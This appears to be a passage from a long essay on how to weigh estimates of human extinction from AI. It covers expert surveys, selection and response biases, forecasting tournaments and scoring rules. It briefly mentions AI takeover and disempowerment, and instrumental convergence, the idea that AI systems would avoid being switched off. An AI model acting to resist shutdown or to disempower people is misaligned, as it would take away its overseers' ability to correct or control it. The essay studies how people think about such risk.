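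The arithmetic mean makes sense for a reader who thinks one of the three has roughly the right picture of AI but doesn't know which. If all three are equally likely to be right, the overall probability is the plain average. If they aren't, the average should be weighted, so a reader who is 80% sure that LeCun is right, and gives Hinton and Bengio 10% each, should end up at about 3.5%. The mean also has a weakness, because one person who says 99.9% can pull a group of three above 33% even if the other two say zero.

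The geometric mean suits a reader who takes an extreme figure as a sign of strong evidence. Moving from Hinton's odds to LeCun's would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1,760 against extinction. If LeCun has such evidence and his colleagues haven't seen it, his estimate should dominate the result. If all three learn a new fact and multiply their odds by the same likelihood ratio, the geometric mean, unlike the arithmetic mean, gives the same result whether the reader pools their estimates before or after the update.

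Readers would need a reason to trust LeCun's figures at that extreme, such as a long record in which events he rated at one in ten thousand happened about that often. Checking this would take tens of thousands of forecasts, and nobody has made that many about anything like extinction. He may just mean that the idea is absurd, much as Hinton means that it is serious. The arithmetic mean is therefore easier to defend for these three people.

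The choice of averaging rule can matter more than a discount for affiliation. If a reader gives LeCun half the weight of the others because he has an AI company to run, the arithmetic mean rises from 11.7% to 14.0%, and the probability implied by the geometric mean of the odds rises from 1.6% to 4.4%. Replacing Hinton's 15% with his independent impression, counted as 50%, raises the arithmetic mean more, from 11.7% to 23.3%.

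## Surveys of AI researchers: how the answer changes with who is asked and how

When a reader combines the estimates of only three scientists, changing one estimate or the averaging method can make the result several times larger or smaller. A survey of thousands of researchers removes that problem. It also reaches people journalists wouldn't think to ask, who have little reason to sound more alarmed or calmer than they are because their names won't appear next to their answers.

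The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace has led four times since 2016 through AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the 2023 round, which produced the often-quoted 5% figure, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They contacted every author they could trace who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues, and offered $50 for taking part. Of those with working addresses, 2,778 people (15%) replied.

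### Four ways of asking

Grace and her colleagues asked about the worst outcomes in four ways. Each respondent got one of the first three questions below, chosen at random, and almost everyone also got the fourth.

| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
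| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Machines that outdo people at every task turn out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, since people could also use a system they control to build a terrible weapon. The second question therefore describes a narrower event than the first and should get a lower number, but it got a higher one. Different people answered each question, so no respondent gave contradictory answers. The gap between the two means is unlikely to be due to chance, because it is about 2.7 times its standard error and the 2022 survey had a gap in the same direction. Naming a mechanism probably raised the estimates by making the disaster easier to imagine.

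For the fourth question, respondents had to assume that such machines will exist and divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. That assumption should normally raise the estimate, and "extremely bad" covers at least as much as the first question does, yet the mean for "extremely bad" was only 9%. People apparently give the worst outcome a lower probability when they must also assign probabilities to good ones.

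The choice of average matters even more. On the first question the mean is three times the median, because a minority gave very high numbers. The median shows what a typical researcher thinks. The mean suits someone who thinks one faction is roughly right but can't tell which, as with the three Turing Award winners. Depending on the question and the average, a writer can truthfully report a figure as low as 5% or as high as 19%.

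The wording of the question also affected researchers' forecasts of when machines will outdo people at every task. Some respondents estimated the probability of this happening within a given number of years, and others estimated how many years it would take to reach a given probability. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second group's implied the same chance within 17. Grace and colleagues treat such gaps as evidence that even the combined forecasts may be inaccurate. When college graduates were asked about extinction, a change of format moved their answers far more than this.

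### From 5% to 10%

AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Scott Alexander cited this survey against the idea of a corporate plot. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the main results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). On the general question, the first in the table, the median had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three wordings, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

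The doubled median overstates the change because people answer in round numbers. Suppose 51 of 100 respondents say 5% or less and 49 say 10% or more, so the median is 5%. If two people move from 5% to 10%, the median becomes 10%, but the mean rises by only 0.1 percentage points. In both 2023 and 2024, about half of the researchers gave at least 10%. In 2023 that share ranged from 41% to 51%, depending on which of the three questions they were asked.

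The results came out in September 2026, more than 18 months after the respondents answered, according to Portfolio. Respondents couldn't have been reacting to Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essays or the attack on Hugging Face, so the 10% median is separate evidence that many researchers were already worried. It can't be used to measure how those events affected their estimates.

Researchers' estimates of when advanced AI will arrive have changed much more than their estimates of extinction risk. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which they gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and in the 2024 survey it moved to 2042. The mean answer to the general extinction question rose only from 15.7% to 16.2% between 2022 and 2023. These results may be consistent, because the extinction question has no deadline, so an earlier arrival makes extinction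 more likely only insofar as it leaves people less time to prepare.

### Who answered and who asked

Most of the researchers Grace contacted for the *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) did not reply. One reader objected that many researchers don't seem very concerned about AI's risks, so they may never have opened the survey and would have answered differently from those who replied.

A modest difference in response rates could change the headline result. On the fourth question in the table, 57.8% of respondents gave the worst outcomes a probability of at least 5%. If people with that view were 1.4 times as likely to reply as everyone else, slightly fewer than half of all the researchers invited would hold it, and the true median would be below 5%. Differences of this size occur. Grace notes in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a long reply to the survey's critics, that women replied at about two-thirds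 of the usual rate.

Her best arguments concern what people knew when they decided whether to take part. The 2023 invitation gave the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Both medians would still have been 5% even if the 5% who dropped out had been the least worried, and the least worried 5% of the rest had skipped the second extinction question. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of superhuman machines also had a median of 5%, and they are unlikely to have taken the survey to sound an alarm.

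These points make it hard to believe that worried people flooded the survey, but they do less to rule out a milder bias, in which researchers who think all such forecasting is silly don't respond. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part because he thought many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who expect AI to bring disaster. In 2024 AI Impacts let people who declined say why. Only 12 did, and two of them gave reasons of this kind, such as not wanting to draw attention to long-term risks at the expense of present ones. Grace notes that this would put objectors at about 10% of those who didn't reply. She doubts the share is that high, and says that even 10% would have only a small effect on the results.

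Other biases may push the result up or down. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates replied less often than average. Their median was 10%, against 5% for those who had studied in North America and Europe, so the result would be slightly higher without that response bias.

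AI Impacts, one of the organisers, belongs to the community of people concerned about AI risk, and recipients who noticed this might have been more or less willing to reply. In 2022 Grace sent out some invitations with different logos, including those of Oxford, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and others with no logo. Response rates were 8 to 9% for every combination of logos, though she changed other things at the same time and doesn't call it a careful experiment.

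Open Philanthropy, whose main donor is the Anthropic investor Dustin Moskovitz, paid for the 2023 survey, so the survey is less independent of the AI companies than its anonymous respondents are. Grace replies that funding for this kind of work is easy to find, so there is little reason to please any one funder, and that much of the money goes to paying respondents in order to reduce bias. A sceptic could answer that a funder who agrees with the organisers doesn't need to pressure them. The procedure is a better safeguard, because the organisers registered their analysis in advance and have kept the main questions almost unchanged since 2016, which leaves them few opportunities to steer a new round towards a preferred result.

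The survey's defenders have least to say in support of merging extinction with disempowerment. Grace wanted to include futures that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people survive. She concedes that nobody can tell how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction, and that there is some evidence the share is low, because respondents often wrote about other outcomes in their comments. If a researcher answered 10% and literal extinction made up a third of that risk, their probability of extinction would be a little over 3%. The survey supports a claim about severe and permanent harm much better than a claim about everyone dying.

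### Industry and academia

In the 2023 survey, many researchers who work for companies and many who don't answered the same questions, which allows a comparison that the careers of Hinton, Bengio and LeCun did not. The median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5% in both groups. On the question with five outcomes, industry researchers were slightly more hopeful. Their median was 12.75% for extremely good outcomes, compared with 10% in academia, and 30% for outcomes that are good on balance, compared with 25%. Both groups gave a median of 5% to extremely bad outcomes.

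This is decent evidence that working in industry doesn't, in general, make researchers much more or much less afraid of extinction. It also counts against the suspicion that the fear comes mainly from people with a product to sell. But two groups with the same median can differ a lot. If 60% of each group says 5%, and the rest say 10% in one group and 50% in the other, both medians are 5% but the means are 7% and 23%.

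"Industry" also covers anyone who publishes research while employed by a company, whatever the company makes. Hubinger's colleagues are a small and unusual part of that group. According to Portfolio, the organisers think the 2024 sample has too few researchers from the frontier companies, which now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names. Such researchers are also scarce among experts chosen for their work on risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) consulted 272 of these experts, and only 9 of the roughly 227 who stated their type of employer worked at a frontier AI company.

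*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, some at universities and some at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that automation would lead to explosive growth.

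Frontier researchers might be more convinced because they can see the work speeding up, or because people who expect explosive growth choose to work at frontier companies. Twenty-five interviews can't separate these explanations, and they didn't produce a probability of extinction for each group. Nobody has published the comparison most relevant to Hubinger's figure, between a large random sample of frontier-company staff and academics with similar training.

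### A 10% chance and a 3% worry

Another large survey seems to contradict Grace's. In 2025, Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London published an analysis of replies from 4,260 AI researchers, only 3% of whom named existential risk as their greatest worry. On its own, that result would suggest that hardly anyone in the field takes extinction seriously.

One survey measures how likely researchers think extinction is, and the other measures which outcome worries them most. If every researcher put extinction at 10% but ranked it second among their worries, none would name it as their greatest. A researcher who thinks AI is almost certain to fill the internet with lies, and has a one in ten chance of ending civilisation in 2070, may well name the lies as the greatest worry.

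Grace's respondents show the same pattern within a single survey. In the 2024 round, 83% thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, 77% thought so of the manipulation of public opinion, and 46% thought so of powerful AI with badly set goals. In 2023, more than half called alignment a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems. About 55% also thought other people's fears about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of the research.

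The 3% is still a reason to ask how firmly researchers hold their percentages. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 800 million lives, more than almost any other harm on the list could cause. Anyone who ranked worries by probability times severity would nearly always put extinction first. Most people probably don't rank them that way, and many who say 10% may be thinking of disempowerment. But some may have given a number that doesn't affect how they feel or act.

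Their views on the pace of research raise a similar doubt. In the 2024 survey, 34% said that faster progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 29% chose the current speed, and 51% gave the worst outcomes a probability of at least 10%. These shares add up to 114%, so if the people who answered the two questions had similar views, at least 14% put the risk that high and didn't want to slow down. They may believe that faster progress brings safety or great benefits, or they may have answered 10% without much thought.

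The response rates of the two surveys are easy to compare wrongly. AI Impacts compares its own 2023 rate of 15% with a rate of 4% for O'Donovan's survey, but O'Donovan's team reports 7.6%. The 7.6% includes everyone who started the questionnaire, while the 4% includes only the 4,260 people whose answers were analysed. If those 4,260 were 4% of the people invited, the team wrote to roughly 106,000 researchers, and about 8,000 started the questionnaire.

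Grace's survey had a higher response rate than O'Donovan's, whether we count everyone who opened it or only usable replies. About 15% of the people who looked at Grace's 2023 questions left without answering any, so around 18% of those invited must have opened the survey, compared with 7.6% for O'Donovan's. Grace's 2024 round had 1,580 usable replies to 19,874 invitations, or 8%, only twice O'Donovan's rate. Each analysis is missing more than nine in ten of the researchers invited, so the difference in response rates is a weak reason to trust one and dismiss the other.

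### Why specialists are more worried

People who specialise in AI safety give higher numbers than AI researchers in general. In February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, its organisers surveyed people who lead or influence work on existential risks. The 59 who allowed their answers to be published gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and a mean of 34%. Their median is two and a half times that of Grace's 2024 respondents, even though it covers only the years before 2100.

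A less eminent group, the audience at a public event at Harvard, gave even higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports their answers to an adapted version of the 2023 question, which the organisers asked before the discussion began. The mean was 50.5%, and the median fell in the 40–60% band. The question differed slightly from the original, referring to "unimpeded" progress and offering answer bands, and AI had advanced in the two years since the survey. The paper also points to self-selection, because people who attend an event about human extinction from AI are more likely than others to be worried about it already.

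Recorded interviews have the same problem. Soon after Coxon resigned, the nonprofit Palisade Research published conversations with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Czech site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented.

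Specialists may give higher numbers because they know more. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a 2025 paper and found that they fell into two camps, which saw AI as either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. The least concerned were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. Hinton's main reason for concern is close to this idea, so many people who dismiss the danger may never have heard the best-known argument for it.

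On the other reading, researchers acquire the knowledge because they are already concerned. People who think astrology is nonsense also know few of its technical terms, and nobody takes that as evidence that they are wrong. If 200 of 1,000 AI researchers put the risk at 20% and the other 800 put it at 2%, and 30% of the worried group and 3% of the unworried group go into safety work, the safety field will have 60 worried members and 24 unworried ones. Its average estimate will be about 15%, and the average outside it just under 5%, without anyone having learned anything or changed their mind.

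The 2023 survey shows a modest version of the pattern. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median probability of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, against 5% for those who had thought little about it. Grace and colleagues say they can't tell whether thinking about the subject made people more concerned or whether concerned people chose to think about it more. Their appendix also reports a larger gap, with 71% of the first group and 34% of the second giving extremely bad outcomes a probability above 10%. But another table in the appendix gives the first group a median of 5% on the same question, which is impossible if 71% of them answered above 10%. The gap between 5% and 9% is therefore the safer result to use.

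Researchers could test the two readings by randomly choosing people to study the arguments for and against the danger, and asking for their estimates before and after. Choosing the reading list would be difficult because most explanations of instrumental convergence come from people who are worried about it, so someone who learns the idea usually hears the case for alarm at the same time. Their estimate could rise because of what they had learned about AI or because of the people they had begun listening to. David Robinson's change of mind at OpenAI was hard to interpret for the same reason.

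Until someone runs such a test, a reader has to guess how much of the gap between the safety leaders' 25% and the ordinary researchers' 10% comes from knowledge. If all of it does, the 25% should largely replace the 10%. If it all comes from selection, the 25% adds almost nothing, because the reader already knew that some researchers are very worried. A reader who attributes a third of the gap to knowledge would settle on about 15%.

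The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found a more complicated relation between closeness and confidence in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his history of nuclear missile guidance. The engineers who produced the evidence on the missiles' accuracy knew its weak points and had doubts. People committed to the missile programme who relied on that evidence but did not produce it were the most certain. Opponents of the programme and supporters of rival technologies, who stood furthest away, were very uncertain. MacKenzie called the dip in uncertainty in the middle group the certainty trough.

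This suggests that, in AI, the most confident assurances of safety will probably come from people who sell, manage or build on models without studying how they fail, while people who test models for dangerous behaviour will have more doubts. The first group are often called experts, but a listener should be wary of giving their confidence extra weight. Marks's impression that concern rises with seniority at Anthropic fits this only partly, because senior staff include managers as well as scientists.

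MacKenzie studied doubts about whether a technology works as its makers claim, which are different from a high probability of extinction. An engineer who is unsure whether an alignment method works might put extinction at 5% or at 50%. The certainty trough also doesn't explain why some people in AI safety are extremely confident that disaster is coming. MacKenzie's work is most useful as a warning not to assume that confidence increases steadily with expertise. Grace's survey can't test his finding, because "industry" and "academia" don't measure how far someone is from the evidence.

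### A thousand researchers and twenty witnesses

A large sample makes a survey precise about what researchers think. In 2023 the mean answer to the general question was 16.2%, with a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, so a different random sample of similar people would have given nearly the same mean. The standard error doesn't measure how close that mean is to the real risk, because researchers can all make the same mistake.

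Goldman's point about a second expert who follows the first applies to a thousand as well. A standard formula from sampling theory shows how strongly. If N respondents make errors with an average correlation of ρ between any two of them, their average is as reliable as that of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent respondents. A correlation of 0.05 sounds negligible. But with 1,489 respondents, the number who answered the extinction questions in 2024, the formula gives about 20. A sample ten times as large would still give about 20. If the correlation is 0.2, any large survey is worth only about five independent people.

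The number of independent answers in a survey matters a great deal when a reader combines them by multiplying likelihood ratios. Suppose each researcher's answer is only weak evidence that the danger is large, with a likelihood ratio of 1.1. A thousand independent answers would multiply the odds by more than 10⁴¹, enough to make almost anyone certain, while twenty would multiply them by about 6.7. Nobody believes that a survey could settle the question, which implies that nobody really regards a thousand respondents as independent.

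Language models are an extreme example of agreement without independence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the general question. Their median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human experts. Models learn from much the same text, including articles about Grace's surveys, so their estimates most likely reflect the same set of opinions.

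Human researchers vary much more, which suggests that they share less evidence or weigh it differently. But they attend the same conferences, follow the same arguments online and have all heard that Hinton is worried. Some of their opinions also reach the public outside the survey. Bengio and Nanda are both on the list of 2023 participants who agreed to be named, so anyone who counts Bengio's 20%, Nanda's 10% and the survey as three separate pieces of evidence counts each man's opinion twice.

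The problem is clearest among respondents who had thought little about the subject. Their 5% median is Grace's best evidence that enthusiasts did not distort the survey. But these respondents said that they couldn't remember thinking about the subject, or that it had come up in conversation a few times, so they are very unlikely to have reached 5% by examining the evidence. More likely they were repeating what they had heard or choosing a small round number that seemed reasonable, and they would probably have given much the same answer whether alignment was going well or badly. A reader would learn more from 20 researchers who had worked through the arguments separately, from different starting points, than from another thousand replies like these.

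## Forecasting tournaments: subject experts against people with proven forecasting records

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make better predictions, asked specialists to spend months working through the arguments about human extinction and debating them with superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. Superforecasters earn their standing through past accuracy rather than a job in AI, so if they had ended up as worried as the specialists, it would have been hard to attribute the worry to salaries or professional culture.

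### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, about 30 of whom specialised in AI. In a summary written with the institute, Hadshar explains that participants made individual forecasts and then refined them in teams, over four stages. They also wrote out their reasons, and the institute paid bonuses for reasoning that persuaded others. It counted AI as having caused extinction if fewer than 5,000 people were left alive, and a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median estimates were:

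| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The AI experts thought extinction from AI by 2100 about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. But the superforecasters still thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction by then, and when the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce such risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so these figures are a poor guide to what either group thinks now.

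Debate hardly narrowed the gap between the experts and the forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, concluded that neither side had materially moved the other in four months. On the equal-weight view, two groups who regarded each other as equally reliable should have moved a long way toward each other, so presumably these two did not regard each other as equally reliable.

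Karger and his colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe when there is little risk of an embarrassing result. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Hubinger's view would produce the same pattern without any bias, since he thinks current models carry little risk and later ones a great deal. The worried participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was. This error is harder to explain without bias, and suggests they assumed that the opinions of people they knew were typical.

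Some participants had a more mundane explanation. In comments under the announcement, one recalled that he worked with a dozen mostly anonymous users and waited more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another comment gave the drop-out rates as 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, so the experts who finished may not have been typical of those who started. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them consider AI one of the greatest dangers. The 3% is therefore the opinion of about 30 people, many of them probably from circles where concern about AI is common.

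People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases. Part of a person's estimate for AI may therefore reflect a general sense of how fragile humanity is. That sense could be correct, but it didn't come from studying AI, so the person's knowledge of the field is no reason to give it more weight.

### How forecasters earn a record

Tournaments commonly use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting an event that happened as 1 and one that did not as 0. Lower scores are better. For a forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance:

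If it rains: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04

If it stays dry: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

One day's score is little evidence of her skill, so judges average her scores over many forecasts. The average partly reflects calibration, which is how closely her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If it rains on about 80 of the 100 days to which she gave an 80% chance, she is well calibrated at that level. But a well-calibrated forecast isn't always useful. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, she could say 30% every morning and be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Her average score would be 0.21, and to improve it she would have to tell wet days from dry ones.

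The Brier score also rewards honesty, because a forecaster gets the best score on average by stating the probability she believes. This incentive disappears when the question is about human extinction. A forecaster can collect a prize for the best score on whether humans will be extinct by 2100 only if humans survive, and in that case the winning answer is 0%. If she wants the prize, she should therefore say 0% even if she believes 90%.

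Even if both groups answered honestly, scoring would barely separate their forecasts. If humanity survives to 2100, the AI experts' 3% will earn a squared-error score of 0.0009 and the superforecasters' 0.38% a score of about 0.00001. That difference is less than a fiftieth of the difference between forecasting a 70% and an 80% chance of rain on one day when it does rain.

### Predicting the other forecasters

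Shortly before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting contests were badly suited to this subject because results arrive so slowly. For questions about the years after 2030, the tournament instead used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the closest predictions scored highest. The hope is that if the others are thinking carefully about the evidence, the best way to predict their answers is to do the same.

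Forecasters can be scored before 2100 on how well they predict other people's opinions, but such a score can't reveal a mistake that everyone shares. It also gives no credit for knowing something the others don't. Suppose a researcher finds strong evidence that the risk is 20%, while everyone else, who hasn't seen it, says 2%. She gets the best possible score by predicting that they will say 2%.

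In the tournament, the people with the best reciprocal scores were less worried. The top fifth of superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.088% for human extinction from AI by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts gave 0.24%. These lower figures deserve more weight if skill at predicting opinions correlates with skill at predicting the distant future. Some evidence links it to accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether this extends to long-range ones.

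Another difficulty, Hadshar points out, is that superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community who often discuss forecasts with one another, so they may simply know what their friends think. The top fifth of AI experts also consisted of only five people.

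### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute then ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents worked together to find out why the two sides had failed to agree. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in March 2024, describes 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other people in effective altruism had recommended the concerned experts.

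Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, counting a collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. Over eight weeks, the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many of those who changed their estimates said the project's arguments weren't the reason.

Scientists who work with their opponents on other subjects report more changes in belief. In the survey behind *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. But those scientists could often test their disagreement with a study. The AI groups had to look for events by 2030 that would change their minds, and one of the best they found would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between them.

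The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main reason they disagreed. They also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work.

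The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Their estimates were much closer for a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Much of their apparent disagreement about whether AI would do terrible harm was therefore about timing.

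The two groups reached these estimates from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others, as when humans spread across the continents and many large mammals died out. The concerned group was also more willing to trust a long theoretical argument.

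A commenter under the institute's post suggested that the concerned side had to rely on theory, since anyone who predicts a break with the past has no record to point to. Another commenter replied that this was probably true, but that the sceptics' refusal to change their minds should still count heavily against the concerned side. If an argument barely sways intelligent people with good forecasting records, this second commenter argued, it probably isn't strong enough to overcome the poor record of long arguments about the future. The second commenter also said that people in AI safety have more at stake, because if they are right they are among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster could raise her estimate to 2 or 3% without losing much.

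The two groups' stakes are unequal, but superforecasters aren't neutral either. They built their reputations largely by starting from how often similar things have happened, and this method gives a low answer for anything that has never happened. More troubling, in both groups, one of the events that would most change participants' minds was a change of mind among their peers. If each person is waiting for the others, eleven people who agree may provide little more evidence than one or two.

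### How the short-range forecasts turned out

The tournament also included questions about the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that had answers by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public.

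On AI, both had expected much slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
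| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' gives a likelihood ratio for each result. All four results had largely the same cause, the rapid improvement of language models. Counted as a single result with a typical ratio, they favour the experts' picture of AI progress by about 2.8 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that would require the results to be independent. So people who work on AI knew something useful about its progress, though even they gave the Olympiad result less than one chance in eleven.

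Experts were too optimistic about climate technology. The median expert forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster forecast $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. An expert who expects a technology to advance quickly may be well informed or just enthusiastic, and a reader in 2022 couldn't have told which from the forecasts alone.

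The institute also compared participants' short-range accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so the most accurate participants were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the others.

### From short questions to extinction

This is the most direct test so far of whether skill on short-term questions should settle the argument about extinction, and it gives no reason to prefer the optimists or the pessimists. But it isn't a very powerful test. The most and least accurate groups differed only slightly, and individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. The rule did well because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. The same rule would give extinction a probability of zero, so success on such questions can't show whether zero is right.

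Superforecasters earned their reputations mainly on political and economic questions that had answers within about two years. Testing very small probabilities, such as the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by AI, takes far more questions. Suppose events to which a forecaster gives 0.38% really happen 3% of the time. If she made 38 separate forecasts of this kind, there would still be a 31% chance that none of the events happened, leaving her record looking perfect. Bringing that chance below 5% would take about 100 forecasts, all of them about events as unusual as extinction by AI.

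Although the superforecasters' worst mistakes were about AI, doubt that advanced AI will arrive seems to explain only part of their low extinction figure. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. On this assumption, the median probability of extinction by AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who replied, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts. The superforecasters' estimate was still only a sixth of the experts', compared with about a ninth before.

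The comparison isn't exact. The later question asked about extinction from any cause, so AI's share of the 1% may be smaller. On the other hand, if artificial general intelligence arrived in 2030, there would be 40 more years for something to go wrong than if it arrived in 2070. People who misjudged how quickly AI would improve may also have misjudged how dangerous it would be. But most of the gap appears to come from disagreement about what advanced AI would do, and benchmark scores are little evidence of that.

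Some good forecasters give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. A commenter on the institute's announcement cited Samotsvety, a group with an excellent record, and the forecasting site Metaculus as examples, but acknowledged that these few examples might not be typical.

A good record is therefore mainly evidence of general forecasting skill. When a superforecaster gives 0.38%, a listener can be fairly confident that she understands probabilities and has thought about how often forecasts of disaster come true, but can't assume that she is as accurate about extinction as she is about elections. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that he wanted the tournament to put each group's starting point on record, and that they might both be wrong.

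### Asking for "one in X"

The institute also showed some members of the public the odds of rare events, such as the one in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them for the probability of human extinction in the form "one in X". Their answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of members of the public who gave a percentage. A difference that large would turn an answer of 5% into roughly one in 20 million.

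A reader of the announcement wondered whether expert estimates might be products of the same effect. If most people usually see percentages between 1 and 99, someone who wants to say "possible but extremely unlikely" may choose 2% without meaning one chance in 50. An institute employee, speaking for himself, replied that the result had surprised everyone, but that experts already had well-considered views and superforecasters were more used to thinking about probabilities, so both groups would probably be less affected, though nobody had tested by how much.

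Katja Grace discusses the experiment in AI Impacts' reply to critics of its survey. She argues that someone who believes the probability is 0.0001% but feels obliged to give a whole number should write 0 or 1, so it is hard to see why they would write 5. Many researchers also gave 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if those were confused attempts to express a tiny number. She adds that the effect has appeared only once, as far as she knows, and that the lower answers might be no more reliable than the percentages. Her weakest argument is that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject don't give lower figures. Those researchers may have thought about it a lot because they were already worried.

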